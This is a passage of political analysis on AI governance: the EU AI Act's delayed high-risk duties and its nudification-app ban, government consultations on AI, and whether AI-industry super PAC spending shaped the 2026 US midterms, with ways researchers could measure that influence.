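Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the high-risk duties stayed the same. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives the official reason for the delay, which was to support companies as they comply. There was a practical case for the delay because the act relies on detailed technical standards to tell companies how to meet their duties, and the standards bodies were running late.

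In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but four months later it proposed a delay of up to 16 months. Lobbying may explain the change, but so could the late standards. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. The final law has fixed dates, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards are ready early. This slightly favours the lobbying explanation, though fixed dates are also easier to plan for, and legislators may have chosen them for that reason.

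European polls don't show whether the public minded the delay. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey for the Commission, 84 percent of Europeans said that AI needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency at work. Someone who agrees with that could still prefer to wait for proper standards. A fair question about the delay would have mentioned both that the standards were late and that unchecked hiring systems might wrongly reject people in the meantime.

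The delay didn't satisfy critics of the act either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the rules without fixing the overregulation.

### Why one law both loosened and tightened the rules

Legislators added the ban on nudification apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, to the Commission's proposal in 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real women and children. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

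ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an essay by the public policy professor Philip Haynes, attributes the mixture to a wider debate over how to balance innovation, competitiveness and protection. The balance differed between the two measures because different people stood to lose. High-risk duties would cost thousands of businesses money, while most of the people the duties protect don't know it. A job applicant, for example, rarely finds out that a program caused the rejection. The victims of nudification apps are easy to picture, and the apps have few respectable defenders. Both facts also helped the Take It Down Act pass Congress.

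Supporters of the ban also had a good reason to attach it to this bill, which was very likely to pass because anyone who wanted the delay needed a law before August 2. In Kingdon's terms, the deadline for passing the delay opened a policy window for the ban. The ban may also have made the delay easier to defend, since Parliament announced the two in a single headline.

The omnibus is poor evidence for choosing between the view that organised interests decide policy and the view that majorities win on salient issues, because both predict this outcome. But as in Colorado, the long wait before enforcement gave businesses a second chance to change the law.

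### What governments did with public comments

Governments sometimes ask the public directly, by inviting written comments before they decide. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations on AI:

| Country | Subject | Time to comment | Comments | Who commented most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2023 | Safe and responsible AI | About nine weeks | 510 | Individuals, 36% of published comments |
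| United States, 2024 | AI models that anyone can download | About five weeks | 326 | Individuals, 74% |
| Colombia, 2024 | A national plan for ethical AI | Nine days | 73 | Academics, 58% |

That is roughly one comment for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians and one million Americans. Australia did the most to reach people, with a virtual town hall for 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings. It was also asking for comments while a royal commission was reporting on Robodebt, a government scheme that used an automated system to demand money unlawfully from people on welfare.

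Aaronson and Moreno looked for evidence that the comments had changed anything and traced one effect. Australia set up a temporary expert group after submissions asked for specialist oversight, but the group ran only until September 2024. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed. The ministry told Moreno that it had used the comments, but the plan kept the draft's structure and content. American officials said they had listened but did not show how. Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments had acknowledged the public but had not been responsive.

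They could only judge by what governments disclosed, so they may have missed some influence. In the American case, many anonymous commenters wanted AI models to stay open. The final report recommended against restricting open models for the time being, but officials may have reached that view without the comments.

The few hundred people who volunteer to answer dozens of technical questions in a government consultation are not representative of the country, because they tend to work on the subject or feel strongly about it. Consultations can therefore give organised interests another way to be heard, even though ministers can truthfully say that everyone was invited to respond.

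### What the comparison rules out

If the number of veto points decided everything, Britain should have acted first:

| | Who can stop a bill | Binding national or EU duties on frontier developers, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mainly the government | None |
| European Union | The Commission, Parliament, or enough national governments | Yes, since August 2025 |
| United States | Committees, party leaders, 41 senators or the president | None |

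So the filibuster can't be a general explanation for missing AI laws, though it may still stop a particular American bill. Veto points matter once someone in power tries to pass a law. British ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so they can easily pass a law or never introduce one. MPs who want a frontier AI bill can publish reports but can rarely force a vote.

Three cases are too few to say what explains the pattern, and Britain differs from the EU in more than its institutions. The EU has several times as many customers, so it can impose rules with less fear that companies will stay away. It also started work on its AI law in 2021, when AI companies were less rich and governments less worried about falling behind.

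The possible causes of Britain's delay are hard to separate because they all favoured waiting at the same time, but they should have different effects in future. If fear of losing access is the main obstacle, ministers should be willing to legislate once Congress or the G20 adopts similar rules. If they are mainly protecting growth, they will find another reason to wait. If the problem is low salience, a bill should become more likely as the next general election, due by August 2029, approaches, provided that voters still care about AI by then.

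## Whether industry money outweighed voters in the 2026 midterms

The midterms of November 3, 2026 were the first congressional elections in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Democrats won both chambers, and most of the candidates AI groups backed in close races lost. These losses are weak evidence that voters outweighed industry money, because much of the money came from groups that say they want stronger regulation, and most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

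The often-quoted figure of $250 million combines money from the cryptocurrency and AI industries. Cryptocurrency super PACs account for $170.5 million of it, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026).

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to the federal filings Sataua cites. The network's super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million in total, according to Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, so on these figures three households supplied more than 90% of the money.

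By April, the network also said that it and its affiliates had raised a much higher total, more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. A third, Building the Future, began running advertisements in favour of data centres in mid-October.

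Public First formed in response and also has one super PAC for each party. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who opposed the Obernolte-Trahan draft, runs the Democratic one, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, runs the Republican one. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's main funder and notes that critics suspect the company wants rules that would help its own business.

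Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't fully trace who paid for the network's election advertisements.

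The two networks disagree less than their fights suggest. Both accept some guardrails, such as protections for children online, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They differ most over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Public First Action opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them.

AI money was also a small part of election spending. MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC, spent about $471 million (Greenwood, 2026, *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*), six times as much as all the AI super PACs together.

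### The campaign against Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by every published count, so it would be misleading to describe his defeat only as an industry removing a legislator who had regulated it. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) puts the spending for him at nearly $19 million, while Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so the seat did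 not go to an opponent of regulation.

The attack may still have mattered, but one race isn't enough to tell whether Bores would have won or finished further behind if neither network had spent anything.

Leading the Future did not celebrate his defeat. One critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its silence as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the loss. In Utah the same month, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate race after criticising AI super PACs. The White House had earlier pressed Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill.

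After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributes their caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. They may also have had less to gain, since many districts are so safe for one party that the primary decides the seat. Either way, the November results provide little evidence of what Leading the Future could have done if it had spent all its money on close races.

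### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake, the crypto network that Leading the Future copied, told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. In White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, the figures look very different once the races are separated by how close they were:

| Fairshake's races | Won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
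| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 of 92 | 91% |

White's total differs slightly from Fairshake's, but either way, a group that backs enough favourites will have a high win rate even if its money doesn't change any results. In competitive races, Fairshake's candidates won little more than half the time, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. It spent most heavily in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat despite $64 million in crypto spending against him.

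The AI groups had a worse record in close general elections. The table combines results from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026). It includes a third spender, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, whose advertisement in Kansas promoted AI and warned against politicians who would regulate it.

| Group | Race | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
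|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) | No |
| Leading the Future | Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Yes |
| Public First | Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | No |
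| Public First | Florida, 25th District | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | No |
| Public First | Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
| Public First | Nebraska Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Yes |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
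| Alliance for a Better Future | Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |

Leading the Future's side won one of these four races, Public First's won two of four, and Alliance for a Better Future's won none. Only 4 percent of the $6.2 million Leading the Future spent in these races went to a winner. If Leading the Future had also backed 30 candidates in safe seats and all of them had won, it could have truthfully reported 31 wins in 34 races, a rate of 91 percent.

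A single win rate for "AI money" would be meaningless because the groups sometimes backed opposing candidates. The two AI networks did so in Florida's 25th District, so one was bound to win and the other to lose.

Party explains the results much better than views on AI do. Ten of the 12 bets in the table were on Republicans, and of those candidates only Ricketts won. Both bets that helped a Democrat succeeded. Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan, but two of the three Republicans it supported in these races also lost.

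The table slightly understates the groups' success, because some of the money went to primaries, and Buckhout and Marques both won theirs before losing in November. Industry money seems to do better in primaries generally. White, in *Election results*, found that crypto and AI groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. Many of those candidates were probably favourites already, but crypto groups also spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it backing winners. Fewer people vote in primaries, and voters can't use party labels to choose between the candidates, so advertising may have more effect.

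Even a victory doesn't show that voters agreed with a group about AI, since the group's advertisements often didn't mention it. In Texas, American Mission paid about $372,000 to promote Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior", and he won the Republican nomination. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement didn't explicitly mention AI. With money from the same donors, Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

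### Whether AI helped the Democrats

AI super PACs spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 percent to 46.7. Chow writes in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where data centres are common.

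Smith and two co-authors observe in Lawfare that AI was rarely the headline issue, and Gallup's polling on voters' priorities supports this. But AI could still have influenced votes, because campaigns often treated data centres as part of the cost of living. A voter who named prices as the main issue may have been thinking of an electricity bill and blaming a data centre for it.

Democrats would probably have done well anyway. Garofalo (2026) writes in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* that high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party all pointed to a Democratic victory. Garofalo, who works for Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against corporate power, thinks data centres mattered a good deal in state races but warns that "no one thing decides an election".

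Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so data centres decided the race only if they moved at least 2.2 percent of voters from Graham to Andrews. A Republican had won the seat by about ten points in 2020, so the margin shifted by more than 14 points, and data centres would have had to cause about 30 percent of that shift. That is possible, but prices and the war could easily have been enough to elect Andrews without data centres.

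Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "AI boosters". This proves little without knowing how common boosters were among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, about 13 of the 15 losers would be boosters even if AI policy had no effect on who lost. Newsweek also found that party predicted members' positions on data centres, unlike on other AI issues, so supporters of data centres would have lost more often in a year when voters turned against Republicans for any reason.

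Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, far more than the AI super PACs spent in total. On this subject, the side that most of the public agreed with also had more money, so its victories can't show whether public opinion or spending mattered.

### Influence through fear of future spending

Money can affect a law without deciding an election. A legislator who expects an expensive campaign against them may vote the way a super PAC wants, and the super PAC then does not need to spend anything.

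Suppose a senator is deciding whether to support mandatory testing of frontier models. They think a yes vote carries a 20 percent chance of a $10 million campaign against them, which would cut their chance of re-election by 10 points. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. If grateful voters would raise the senator's chances by only one point, the senator votes no, even though there was an 80 percent chance that a yes vote would have drawn no campaign.

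In this example, the threat depends on how much damage the senator expects. If the senator concluded from the defeats of 2026 that a $10 million campaign takes away only four points, the expected loss would fall to 0.8 points and the senator would vote yes.

White thinks something like this has happened to crypto. In 2024 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". Brown had just lost his Senate seat after heavy crypto spending. His return in 2026 gives legislators less reason to believe Armstrong's warning.

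The AI networks never had a comparable success, though Bores's defeat may frighten state legislators who don't look closely at who spent what. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election, enough to repeat its campaign against him twice. Republicans who support data centres now have reason to fear the other side too.

Groups can also gain influence by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. A new member from a safe seat may be grateful for early help, or at least willing to meet with them. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on election spending, argues that such support can decide whether a member backs a bill that the donors oppose. If so, spending on safe seats could affect legislation even though it does little to change election results.

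### How researchers could tell

Researchers could separate the effect of data centres from the national swing by comparing how much the Democratic margin changed since the last election in districts with a planned data centre and in similar districts without one. If the margin moved 12 points in the first group and 9 in the second, the estimated effect would be the 3-point difference, which would be too small on its own to have decided South Carolina.

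The comparison would be misleading if developers chose places that were already moving towards the Democrats, or if Democrats advertised most where they expected to gain. Comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets would help with the second problem, because similar voters would have seen different advertisements. Researchers could study the super PACs' spending in the same way.

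The effect on legislation will take longer to measure. Once Congress votes on testing or on overriding state laws, researchers can compare the votes of members backed by AI money with those of other members. That comparison alone would exaggerate the money's influence, because super PACs choose candidates who already agree with them. Suppose 70 percent of the members Leading the Future supported vote to override state laws, compared with 50 percent of similar members it didn't support. If 65 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second favoured overriding them before Leading the Future spent anything, the money would account for at most 5 points of the 20-point difference.

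Even this would miss the effect of fear, which could change the votes of members the networks never targeted. Retiring members offer a better test, because a super PAC can no longer threaten their seats. If they became more willing to vote for binding AI rules after announcing their retirement, while similar colleagues seeking another term did not, election pressure would be a likely reason. Researchers would still have to separate pressure from donors and pressure from voters, for instance by checking whether the change was larger where AI groups had spent money.
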